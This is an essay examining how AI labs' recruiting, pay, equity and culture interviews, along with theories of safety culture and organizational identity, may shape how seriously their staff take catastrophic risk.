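# How hiring and professional identity shape the safety culture of AI labs

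## What safety culture is and how staff could shape it

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and beliefs that determines how much weight an organization gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as speed or profit. The term comes from nuclear power. Airlines, railways and hospitals later took it up, and researchers now apply it to companies that build artificial intelligence, including the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several founders of these labs have said publicly that the technology carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance that an AI system causes mass harm, up to human extinction, through misuse or by escaping control.

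One explanation of why some organizations take their risks more seriously than others starts with their staff. On this view, the people a lab attracts, hires, trains and loses, and how they see themselves, affect what the lab does when it receives a warning. This explanation has several steps, and any of them could fail. For example, a lab might hire worried people and then ignore them. The ideas needed to examine the explanation come from safety science and organizational psychology, two fields that have mostly worked separately.

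### From Chernobyl to AI companies

An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its summary of the review that followed the reactor explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. The group did not define the term until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which describes it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that ensures safety issues receive "as an overriding priority" the attention "warranted by their significance".

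The group divided this into a framework that managers provide and the response of staff to it. It wanted staff above all to have a "questioning attitude", which meant asking before each task what could go wrong and what would follow if it did. Following good procedures mechanically was not enough. The group expected every plant operator to reply that it did all this already, so it listed signs that an outsider could check. These included whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, whether bonuses depend on output alone, and whether senior management makes sure that attitudes to safety count in selecting and promoting people. The link between hiring and safety culture is therefore almost as old as the term "safety culture". But hiring was one item on a long list, and the group put most of the responsibility on those at the top, writing that safety culture "flows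 down from actions by the senior management".

Other definitions followed, and RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail safety body, says that no universal one exists. The best known is "the way we do things around here". Under the IAEA wording, an organization that puts safety second has no safety culture. The looser usage is better for comparing companies because it allows for a strong, weak or bad safety culture.

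The idea reached AI through an accident in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the operator's lapse as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their growing complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture" (Dobbe, 2022, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*).

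In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to AI firms in general and warn against treating culture as something managers can install like an operating system. In their account, culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the overruling holds only if the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss. They also reject the whole question of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and think it distracts from harms that arise in real systems of people and machines. Many people at the labs would accept their account of organizations without accepting that judgment.

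### How researchers measure it

Shared beliefs are hard to observe, so researchers usually measure safety climate, which is what staff say in surveys about how much safety is valued where they work. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, treat climate as the surface of the culture at a given moment, the part that people can readily report. Climate consists of perceptions that colleagues share, and it differs from personal attitudes. "Management here puts safety first" is a statement about climate, while "accidents are a matter of fate" expresses an attitude. Many questionnaires mix the two, and earlier reviews counted more than fifty different themes among them. In a meta-analysis that Griffin and Curcuruto cite, questionnaires that covered only perceptions of the workplace tended to predict accidents better.

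In *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, Min, Jang and colleagues (2024) measured safety climate by putting five statements to 5,512 employees in a Korean survey. Three concerned management, for example whether it encourages people to follow safety rules even when the schedule is tight. The other two concerned whether co-workers help each other work safely and whether they regard minor accidents as normal. Employees who gave two or more bad answers, 34% of the sample, counted as having an unfavourable climate. Their odds of having had an accident or injury in the past year were 2.2 times those of other employees, after adjustment for sex, income, working hours and several other factors (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 3.51).

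That association is sizeable, but it rests on little data. Only 77 people reported an injury, and each respondent reported both injuries and safety climate at the same time. Someone who has just been hurt at work may well think less of the employer's safety rules as a result.

Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker found in *‘Ladder’‐based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* that organizations rated higher on a ladder of cultural maturity had worse safety outcomes. AI labs also cannot check a safety culture survey against outcomes the way a factory can check one against its injury record. They have no comparable count of catastrophes, and by the time they had one, the survey would be of little use.

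The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advises looking for conflicts between an organization's vision statements and what its people visibly do, then asking what drives the behaviour. This approach needs no questionnaire, so it is practical for companies that outsiders can rarely survey.

Managers do not control everything that such methods measure, because staff bring some of the culture with them. Research described by the London School of Economics covered 13,000 employees in 21 air traffic management centres and traced part of the safety culture to national norms, such as how readily people challenge authority.

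### Three kinds of identity

Climate surveys record what people think their workplace values, but they do not explain why only some employees act on those values. Researchers have turned to identity to account for this difference.

Organizational identity is members' shared answer to the question "who are we as an organization?" Stuart Albert and David Whetten introduced the concept in a 1985 book chapter. The episode *Organizational Identity* of the podcast Talking About Organizations summarizes their three tests. A feature belongs to the identity if members claim that it is central to the organization's character, distinguishes the organization from others, and has continued over time. The staff of a village bakery, for example, might say that they bake by hand (central), that the supermarket does not (distinctive), and that the shop has worked this way for generations (enduring).

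Later writers have doubted the third test. Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000) argue in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability* that identity is fairly fluid because members keep adjusting it to the image outsiders hold of them, and that this fluidity helps organizations change. The doubt seems well placed for companies as young as the AI labs.

Identification is the degree to which a person treats membership of an organization as part of who they are. Ashforth and Mael (1989), in *Social identity theory and the organization*, describe it as a perception of oneness with a group. They argue that a group's prestige, its distinctiveness and the presence of rival groups all strengthen identification, which leads people to act in line with the group's identity and to stereotype themselves and others. A postal worker who feels personally insulted when a newspaper attacks the post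 office identifies with it, but may deliver the mail no better than a colleague who is indifferent to the article. Looking back after 35 years in *Back to the Future*, Ashforth and Mael would give more room to feeling and to internalization, which means taking on the group's values as one's own.

Professional identity is tied to an occupation and its standards and duties, so a person would keep it after changing employers. It can also conflict with what an employer wants. For example, a nurse who refuses to give a dose that looks wrong, believing that no nurse should give it, is acting on a professional identity.

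In *Understanding safety culture and safety citizenship through the lens of social identity theory*, Morgan Tear (2023) analysed safety culture survey data from 1,427 air traffic workers. Tear considered two possible links between safety culture and "safety citizenship", which is safety behaviour beyond the strict requirements of the job, such as helping colleagues or raising concerns. The possible links were how strongly workers identified with the organization and how strongly they believed their colleagues did. Tear held back part of the data and tested the model on it, to check that the model didn't just fit the quirks of one sample.

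Both links accounted for part of the connection between safety culture and behaviour. The link through colleagues was stronger among workers who identified more strongly with their workplace, so people who feel they belong seem to be influenced more by how committed everybody else appears. Survey data of this sort cannot establish the direction of cause, since looking out for colleagues may also make people feel more attached to their workplace.

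Hubert, Abdel Hadi and colleagues (2025), in *Organizational identification moderates the effects of perceived COVID‐19 safety climate*, surveyed 709 employees in the United States, Britain and Germany in spring 2022, as governments were lifting Covid restrictions, and again that summer. Employees who had seen their employer as careful about Covid in spring behaved more carefully at work in summer, however strongly they identified with the employer. Outside work, they were more careful only if they identified strongly with it. Perhaps rules and being watched by colleagues are enough to govern conduct at work, and identity matters more when nobody is checking. This explanation goes beyond the data, but if it is right, identity would matter when a researcher gets an odd test result and nobody else is there to see it.

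Neither study sampled an AI lab, and air traffic control is a favourable case because its purpose is to keep aircraft apart. Identifying with a group strengthens people's commitment to whatever the group values. In a company whose staff see themselves as the people who ship first, identification could work against caution.

### How organizations come to employ similar people

If identity matters, it matters who is there to hold it. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider offered a theory of this in the 1980s under the name attraction-selection-attrition. It has three steps:

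1. **Attraction.** People estimate, consciously or not, how far an employer resembles them, and they apply where the match looks good. This is how Temple University (2018) puts it in an account of research on the theory.
2. **Selection.** Hiring managers favour the applicants who seem to them to fit the organization.
3. **Attrition.** People who turn out to fit badly leave sooner than the others.

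Over the years, the cycle should make people within each organization more alike and organizations more different from one another, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a lab becomes known for releasing products quickly. People who enjoy that apply, interviewers who joined for the same reason favor them, and the more hesitant hires leave after a year. The same process could fill another lab with cautious people. Schneider saw a danger in both cases, since people who are alike may fail to notice that their organization's surroundings have changed.

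In the largest early test, Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, compared personality scores for about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations from a broad range of industries. The scores came from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that is popular with companies but much less so with personality researchers. Personality differed significantly between industries and also between organizations within the same industry, so differences between industries do not fully explain the result.

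It is unclear how much this proves, because with 13,000 people even a small difference is statistically significant. *Homogeneity of Personality in Occupations and Organizations* raises a more basic problem, which is that the usual test measures whether groups differ from one another, not whether the members of each group are alike. Two firms can have different averages even if each employs every sort of person. The paper applied more direct measures of similarity to 1,103 managers in 25 organizations, and the results still generally supported the theory. So did *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (2005), which covered the chief executives and 467 employees of 32 organizations.

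The evidence for the attrition step looks weaker. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* examined personality when people stay or leave and found no support for growing similarity.

Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, compared the personalities of 6,582 people in eight organizations and eight occupations and found similarity within both. A lab full of machine-learning researchers might therefore look uniform even if it chose among them at random. A single snapshot of who works where also cannot separate Schneider's process from socialization, in which newcomers learn how things are done and what is valued. Schneider and colleagues drew their prediction from both ideas. It is fair to conclude that organizations differ somewhat in the kinds of people they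 employ, but a personality questionnaire does not measure whether they differ in how seriously those people take danger.

### The labs, and the steps from applicant to resignation

The frontier labs differ in origin and stated purpose. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety and research company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which says it wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Meta, the social media company that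 Mark Zuckerberg co-founded as Facebook, says it wants to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe. In the same year Liang Wenfeng, who also co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in China to pursue artificial general intelligence.

These statements are claims about identity, so by Schein's advice they are a place to start looking. Staff can shape a lab's safety culture only if three further conditions hold. First, the lab's mission, pay and reputation must attract some kinds of applicant more than others. Second, the lab must hire people for their values as well as their skill, for instance by using a culture interview, which tests a candidate's values and motives. Third, what newcomers learn on the job must reinforce those values, or at least not undo them.

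How staff see the lab and their own work could also shape its safety culture. Pride in a good cause might make them attentive to warnings, but it might also lead to moral licensing, in which people behave worse after doing, or being credited with, something good. Staff may also gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about the Challenger space shuttle disaster, called the normalization of deviance. Much may depend on whether the people who build the models share the concern of the safety staff, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the models' risks.

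Finally, somebody who sees a problem has to raise it inside the organization, which is called voice, and somebody with authority has to act on it. Rules, ownership and competition may decide the outcome regardless of what the staff think. If the worried employees give up and resign, the people who remain will interview the next applicants.

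## Who applies: mission, pay and reputation

An employer's purpose, pay and reputation influence who applies, and so shape its staff before it starts selecting them. This is the attraction step in Schneider's cycle. Economists have modelled it and tested it in field experiments, in which an organization randomly varies how it advertises a real job across places or people. Two of the most detailed experiments involve village health workers in Zambia and Uganda. Their work is very different from that of a machine-learning lab, but the experiments show what can happen when an employer offers both a good cause and a good career.

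### Low pay as a filter

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models workers who care about their employer's mission, such as doctors committed to saving lives or researchers committed to advancing knowledge. The probability that a worker's project succeeds equals the worker's effort, *e*. Success brings the worker a bonus *b*, plus a private satisfaction θ if the worker believes in the mission, while effort reduces the worker's gain by *e*²/2. The expected gain for a worker who believes in the mission is therefore *e*(*b* + θ) − *e*²/2, which is highest when *e* = *b* + θ. Belief in the mission raises effort as much as a bonus increase of θ would, at no cost to the employer.

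In the model, an employer values success at π and a worker values it at θ. If workers have no good alternative, the employer does best by offering a bonus of (π − θ)/2, or no bonus if the worker values success more than the employer does. If π is 0.6, a worker who is indifferent to the mission (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time, while a worker with θ = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. Employers with a mission therefore want workers who share it, and the only stable arrangement in the model pairs these employers with these workers.

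Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see what each worker values. A lab cannot, but it can select to some extent for people who value its mission by paying less than its rivals. Suppose it pays $300,000 a year for a job that a rival pays $400,000 for, and the jobs are otherwise alike. People will join the lab only if working for its mission is worth at least $100,000 a year to them. If ten equally skilled researchers value the mission at $0, $20,000, $40,000 and so on up to $180,000 a year, five will accept, and they value the mission at $140,000 on average. If the lab raises its pay to $350,000, seven will accept and the average falls to $120,000. At $400,000, nobody gives up any pay by joining, so all ten are willing and the average is $90,000. The researchers who value the mission most are still willing to join, but the lab now needs another way to identify them.

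Low pay is a crude filter even when it works. It favours people with savings and no children. It also selects for devotion to whatever the applicant thinks the mission is, which may not be safety. A researcher who would give up $150,000 a year to help build the first superhuman AI passes as easily as one who would do so to prevent a disaster.

In the model, staff who chose an employer for its mission lose motivation when the mission changes, which is why Besley and Ghatak expect such organizations to be conservative and hard to reform. They have public bureaucracies in mind and see this partly as a drawback. In a lab under commercial pressure to take more risks, the same resistance to change could be useful, provided that staff joined because the lab was cautious.

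### What the field experiments found

In 2010 the Zambian government created a civil service post for health workers in remote areas and set out to recruit two for each of 167 communities. Officials knew that the prospect of a career might attract people who cared less about the community. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of this using two recruitment posters. In half of the 48 districts the poster read, "Want to serve your community?" In the other half it advertised a chance to "gain skills and boost your career" and listed better jobs that might follow, such as nursing. Neither poster mentioned pay. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied rather than what they stood to gain.

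The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results and more ambition. On average, these applicants were also somewhat less prosocial, meaning less inclined to identify with the community and stay in it, but the evidence for this gap is weak (p = 0.237). Among the best-qualified applicants, the estimated gap was zero. Ashraf and colleagues argue that talented people have other options, so they would be unlikely to apply for a village health job unless they cared about the village. The selection panels gave the most weight to qualifications, so the career posters produced recruits who were more able and just as committed. These recruits made 29% more household visits than the others, and the share of young children who were underweight in their districts fell by 25% relative to the other districts.

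Advertising higher earnings did harm in Uganda. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, worked with BRAC, a large development organization, as it recruited part-time health promoters in villages where neither BRAC nor the job had existed before. Promoters visit households and provide checkups before and after childbirth. BRAC pays them no salary, but they earn a margin on the goods they sell, such as soap and salt. Their incomes vary widely, so BRAC could advertise different amounts for the same job. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, leaflets in some villages advertised earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), in others up to 30,000, and in others at least 7,000.

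The highest figure drew about three applicants per vacancy, compared with about two for the lowest, but it put off the people BRAC most wanted. In an earlier version of the study, in Deserranno's thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), women who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the high figure, while women who had never done so were three times as likely. Recruits from villages where the high figure was advertised gave 55% less when asked to donate privately to a health charity, and were 14 percentage points more likely to quit over two years. Some probably quit out of disappointment, since few promoters earned anything near the advertised maximum. But the effect on quitting shrank by 40% when Deserranno controlled for how prosocial the recruits were, so the difference in who applied seems to have mattered too.

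A separate survey helps to explain the result. Of the women who saw the low figure, 40% thought people did this job mainly for the money, compared with 47% of those who saw the high figure.

Differences between the two studies help reconcile their results. The Ugandan women knew neither the employer nor the job, so they took the pay as a clue to what the work involved. Deserranno expects no such effect where applicants know both. That fits an earlier study by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, cited by Ashraf and colleagues, in which higher salaries for civil service jobs attracted better-qualified candidates who were no less prosocial. The Zambian experiment also varied career prospects rather than pay, and it brought in more talented recruits. In Uganda, the promise of higher earnings helped BRAC fill more vacancies but did not attract better-educated recruits to make up for the lost commitment.

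People who might apply to a frontier lab know roughly what it does and what it pays, so the Zambia study seems like the better guide. But the reassuring part of its result depends on talented applicants having better-paid alternatives. If the lab is among the highest-paying employers in its industry, a talented person's decision to apply is weak evidence of their motives.

A good cause can also attract people without any change in pay. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a firm and collected data on more than 1,100 job seekers. Advertising the work as socially oriented raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have. It also attracted people who were more productive and did better work. The social message and higher pay strengthened each other, so an employer may not have to choose between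 them.

Applicants may respond to such messages because they expect the employer to treat them well. In one of two experiments in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, online workers bid 44% less for the same job after learning about the employer's social responsibility. Survey answers from the other experiment, described in *Can companies pay less by doing good*, suggest that workers took the message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. A lab known for caution could similarly attract people who have no view on catastrophic risk but want a fair employer.

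Sorting can also bring an industry people who are bad for it. Gill, Heinz and colleagues (2020) studied this among business and economics students in *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry*. According to ECONtribute's *Financial industry often employs untrustworthy employees*, they asked 265 students at Goethe University Frankfurt about their career plans in 2013, tested their trustworthiness in an experiment, and then followed them for more than six years. Students who were keen to work in finance had behaved in a substantially less trustworthy way, and the least trustworthy students more often ended up working there.

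The researchers measured trustworthiness before the students had started their careers, so the students cannot have learned the habit by working at a bank. This separates selection from socialization, which a one-time study of existing staff cannot do, although it is a single study at one university. It also does not show what drew these students to finance. Pay is the obvious candidate, but prestige would fit too.

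### Reputation and pay at the labs

Nobody has published an experiment of this kind on an AI lab's job adverts. Outsiders rely on accounts from journalists, executives with a stake in the matter and a few employees who write publicly.

In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (May 2024), Lazzaro argued that a reputation for safety was becoming an advantage in recruiting and that Anthropic had gained most from it. The main example was Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI systems. Leike resigned, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and took a nearly identical job at Anthropic. But a lab's safety reputation naturally matters to a safety researcher, and it may matter much less to engineers and salespeople. Lazzaro plausibly suggests that engineers might also avoid a reckless company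 for fear of sharing the blame, but gives no example.

Experienced researchers were then reportedly getting pay packages of up to $10 million, but a year later Meta went far higher. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few leadership roles could bring offers that large. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals, because that would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues.

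It is hard to believe that more than a handful of the people who turned Meta down valued their own lab's mission at the whole difference in pay, as the filter would imply. Some may have doubted that Meta's new team would succeed. Others held shares in their own lab and expected them to rise, so staying was not much of a sacrifice. The filter depends on a person's total expected earnings, and at a fast-growing lab much of that is in shares.

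The same point may explain a worry inside Anthropic. *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, from Axios, cites a source familiar with the matter who says that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. This is one unnamed person's account, but it is what we would expect from the theory. Joining Anthropic looks safer and more desirable in 2026, as it prepares to sell shares to the public, than it did in 2021, when the company was unproven. Some candidates now pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at AI companies.

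Anthropic does not negotiate its offers, Axios reports. This helps preserve some of lower pay's tendency to select for people who care about the mission, since candidates cannot use a rival's bid to recover the money they would give up by joining. The company also asks about money and mission in a culture interview, which would be unnecessary if pay were still enough to select for such people.

In a comment on the blog post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, leogao, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that many people who fear AI could cause human extinction "just refuse to join" the company, and that the vast majority of those who do work there don't regard extinction as a serious possibility. This is one employee's impression, offered as a guess. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had not always been like this, and that it had in effect filtered such people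 out through the signals it sent about safety.

The post explains why such a pattern could matter even if everyone is honest. Suppose a project's true chance of causing disaster is 10%, and people's estimates are scattered around that figure. If a company hires only those who think the risk is low, all its employees will sincerely but mistakenly believe that the project is fine. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* presents this as a hiring policy, but the same thing would happen without one if people with high estimates never applied.

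Refusing to join a lab may be the right decision for the person, but it leaves the job to somebody less worried. If cautious people gather at the lab with the best reputation, that lab becomes more cautious and its rivals less so. Whether this makes the world safer depends on which lab builds the most dangerous system, and applicants cannot know that in advance.

### Shares and the judgment of risk

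Pay can also affect how employees think once they have joined, especially when it comes as equity (shares in the company or rights to them). For example, two employees might have to judge whether a new model is safe to release, one with shares worth $4 million and the other with only a salary. If the release would raise the company's value by 5%, a favourable verdict would gain the first employee $200,000 and the second nothing. This could bias the first employee's judgment even if they are honest, by leading them to look a little harder for flaws in an alarming test result than in a reassuring one.

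Equity is a particularly poor guide to catastrophic risk because a share cannot fall below zero, so shares lose no more value if the world ends than if the company goes bankrupt. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* gives the example of a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of a fifth of its market share. If share value follows market share, an investor who cares only about money prefers to risk destroying the world, because the shares keep 90% of their value on average with that risk and only 80% without it.

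Employees are investors, but they and their families would also die in an AI catastrophe. There is also some reason to doubt that money drives the most influential employees. According to leogao, many senior staff at OpenAI no longer work for financial gain and instead want to achieve something great in machine learning or be part of something important. Very able people who care mainly about money, on this account, tend to leave after a few years. It is reasonable to suspect that equity shifts risk judgments at a lab, but no study has measured how far.

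Some critics of the labs propose paying risk evaluators in cash rather than shares. Auditors follow a similar rule and may not own shares in the companies they audit. Anthropic already accepts the idea at the top of its structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a trust of "financially disinterested" trustees with the power to elect most of the board. The people who test the models are closer to the evidence than any trustee, so the case for removing financial interest seems at least as strong for them.

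At a company whose shares have multiplied in value, a cash salary is a large pay cut, so the proposal would deter some good candidates. By the logic of the filter, those who still took the job would care about it a good deal. But they wouldn't be independent, because they would still have a boss, colleagues who hold shares and a job that depends on the company's survival.

Defenders of the labs answer that many of their shareholders do not intend to keep the money. Amodei has repeatedly pledged to donate 80% of his wealth, his co-founders have made similar pledges, and some staff have pledged shares too. These pledges weaken the charge of greed, but they do less to remove bias. Someone with shares worth $5 billion who gives away 80% still has $1 billion. Donors also have a further reason to want the share price to rise, since it would mean more money for causes they care about, and this may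 sway them more than personal gain.

Anthropic's founders could also give away their shares without giving up power. Under the planned structure, a company of the seven co-founders will hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no right to any profit, so they could donate everything else they own and still outvote the other shareholders on those matters. If leogao is right that senior people care most about shaping the future, paying them in cash would not weaken their strongest reason for wanting the company to succeed.

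## What interviews select for

Every frontier lab tests skill, but when many applicants are skilled enough, its other tests can decide who gets in. Most public knowledge of these other tests comes from executives, a few candidates and firms that sell interview coaching. The executives and the coaching firms have reasons to make the process sound demanding.

### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic's test of values is the best documented. Its president, Daniela Amodei, who had led recruiting at OpenAI, introduced a culture interview from the start. In Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), she advises founders to write down their values, with examples of them in practice, and to assess candidates against them. She warns that interviewers otherwise hire people for being "sort of like me".

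Axios reports that every candidate goes through this interview, which a nominated employee conducts. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered milder questions about safety trade-offs that could cost revenue. The accounts may differ because, according to a former employee, the company suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it.

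The question about the stock seems fairly new. Two former employees told Axios that it had not always been part of the interview, and posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, suggest that interviewers were asking it in 2025. It would have meant less when the shares were worth little. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the average stake among its 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). Early employees presumably hold much of the stock, but a new hire still has a good deal to lose.

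One Blind user reported telling an interviewer honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and said the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is hard to interpret. A person can be miserable about losing a fortune and still vote for a decision that would cause the loss. An interviewer who marks the answer down may be selecting for devotion or for willingness to claim it.

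*Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, a 2026 guide from the coaching firm interviewing.io, draws on conversations with Anthropic engineers. It describes an hour with non-technical interviewers that several candidates compared to a therapy session. The interviewers ask about times when candidates pushed back on something or changed their minds about a strong belief, and then keep asking how they felt about it. Exponent, another coaching firm, adds that many questions are about what candidates would have done differently, and that interviewers may spend several minutes on a single question.

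Most candidates fail at this round, according to the interviewing.io guide, which attributes the claim to Anthropic's recruiters. This could mean that most people who reach the round fail it, or only that it eliminates more people than any other round. Interviewing.io sells coaching by Anthropic engineers, so it benefits when candidates fear the interview. But Dario Amodei has similarly said that the company has rejected many very talented people because they lacked other qualities it wanted, according to Moneycontrol's *Anthropic News* (2026). Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026) reports that he prefers people who have low ego, like teamwork and care about the public good.

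These qualities have more to do with how people treat colleagues and their own mistakes than with what they believe about AI. The interviewing.io guide advises candidates to be sceptical, because thoughtful disagreement is received better than agreement. But it also reports that people who want to work on frontier AI and cannot explain why putting safety first matters tend not to pass. Apparently, candidates can disagree with Anthropic about many things as long as they accept its mission.

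### Doers, and what other labs look for

OpenAI's recruiters stress initiative instead. In July 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then its head of recruiting, gave an online talk for which about 11,000 people registered. According to OpenAI's write-up, he said "We’re a culture of doers" and "There’s no sitting around asking for permission." He had joined the company to work on AI safety, and he also named its mission as something that attracts candidates. He added that people want to work with like-minded people, whom he described as wanting to jump in at the deep end. That remark closely matches Schneider's account of how organizations come to employ similar people.

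A preference for doers could help or harm safety. An engineer who does not wait for permission might halt a training run that looks wrong, or might release a model before the tests have finished. In older high-risk industries, much of safety consists of asking for permission. A maintenance worker at a chemical plant needs a signed permit before opening a pipe, even if they are sure it is empty. A company that has hired people who are impatient with such procedures will find it harder to introduce them later. Candela was making a recruiting pitch, so his remarks are better evidence of whom OpenAI hoped to attract than of how its interviewers score candidates.

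Anthropic also expects its staff to act without being asked. Its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, tells readers that if something urgently needs doing, "the right person to do it is probably you!" It also asks staff to keep both the risks and the benefits of AI in mind. The clearer difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is that Anthropic tests for concern about safety in a separate interview, while OpenAI's public advice to applicants asks more loosely for people who are inspired by its mission of building safe AI and ready for big challenges.

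Much less is public about the other labs. Google has long assessed applicants for "Googleyness", which its former head of personnel, Laszlo Bock, described in *Work Rules!* (2015) as including intellectual humility, conscientiousness and comfort with ambiguity. It is unclear how far Google DeepMind uses the same criteria. In 2025, xAI's job adverts asked applicants for a statement of the exceptional work they had done. Liang Wenfeng has told Chinese interviewers that DeepSeek looks for passion and curiosity and puts little weight on experience, so it hires many recent graduates. None of this is a test of how applicants think about catastrophic risk. Such tests may exist but be unreported, because journalists have taken far more interest in Anthropic's hiring than in DeepSeek's.

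### How hiring by belief distorts a lab's judgment

Choosing staff by what they believe about a risk makes their beliefs less useful as evidence about it, even when a lab chooses people who take the risk seriously. Vojta Kovařík's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* gives the example of a company that hires only unworried people. Adding numbers to the example shows how far off the staff's beliefs could be.

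Suppose the true risk is again 10%, and qualified applicants' estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 20%. Their average is correct, even though most of the individual estimates are wrong. A lab that hires only people who put the risk below 5% will have staff whose estimates average 2.5%, a quarter of the true figure. If they all consider 5% the highest acceptable risk, they will sincerely support a project with twice that risk.

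Such hiring also makes its own effect hard to notice. The applicants disagree by up to 20 percentage points, but the staff disagree by 5 at most. An employee with doubts could ask fifty colleagues and get reassuring answers from all of them, but those answers would be very weak evidence because the lab did not hire the people who would have answered differently.

This can happen without a strict cutoff. Suppose the chance of joining falls steadily from 100% for someone who sees no risk to zero for someone who puts the risk at 20%. Some people with estimates of 12% or 15% would still join, but the staff average would be about 6.7%. The company might never ask about risk. One comment under Kovařík's post points out that a judgment of "culture fit" could hide this kind of preference.

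Hiring only the most worried people produces the opposite error. If the lab accepts only those who put the risk above 15%, its staff's estimates average 17.5%, and they will reject some projects that are worth their actual risk. Where the harm would be catastrophic, that is probably the better mistake. But people who are very worried about AI and still join a company that builds it usually also believe that the world is safer with their company competing to build it.

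The same arithmetic applies to that belief. Suppose a lab has no effect on the overall danger, but applicants' estimates of its effect are spread evenly from a 10-point increase to a 10-point reduction. If only those who expect a reduction join, the staff will believe, on average, that their lab reduces the danger by 5 points. A commenter on Kovařík's post worries that so many people at so many AI companies think their own company would use power better than whichever one would replace it. Interviews that test for commitment to the mission could make this bias worse, even as they keep out people who don't care about safety.

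These examples all assume that the applicants are right on average. If the true risk were 2%, the lab of unworried people would be close to the truth, by luck. Nobody knows the true figure for advanced AI, so we cannot use the model to work out which lab is mistaken. But it is a reason to give less weight to what a lab's staff think about the danger, whether they think it is high or low, and to ask some people the lab would not have hired.

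OpenAI employee leogao replied to the post that "selective hiring is very real". Besides the worried people who refuse to join, leogao described others who join, become very stressed and leave. But leogao also departed from Kovařík's model, guessing that probably a majority of OpenAI's staff do not really think of artificial general intelligence as a serious prospect, let alone a deadly one. When asked how colleagues could disagree so deeply with their leaders, leogao answered that this is normal, and that the average Amazon employee has no strong opinion on the future of delivery drones either.

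If that is right, many employees have no estimate of the risk, and the company did not need to select people with low estimates. Having no estimate could be easier to change than having a low one, because someone who has never considered a danger may take a warning more seriously than someone who considered it years ago and dismissed it. It could also mean that nobody notices the warning. According to leogao, hiring becomes far harder if a company will take only people who share its aims, so a fast-growing lab has a strong incentive not to require this.

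### Whether an interview can detect values

A lab that does insist on conviction has to distinguish it from a good performance. Candidates can now read what Anthropic's interviewers want and pay to practise it. The interviewing.io guide recommends Dario Amodei's essays and at least one of his long podcast interviews, and advises candidates to choose examples with real ethical weight and to talk about their emotions. It also says that genuine answers are messier than rehearsed ones, and that a candidate giving one might start in the wrong place and then correct themselves. This advice is presumably meant to help candidates be sincere, but they could just as easily use it to fake sincerity.

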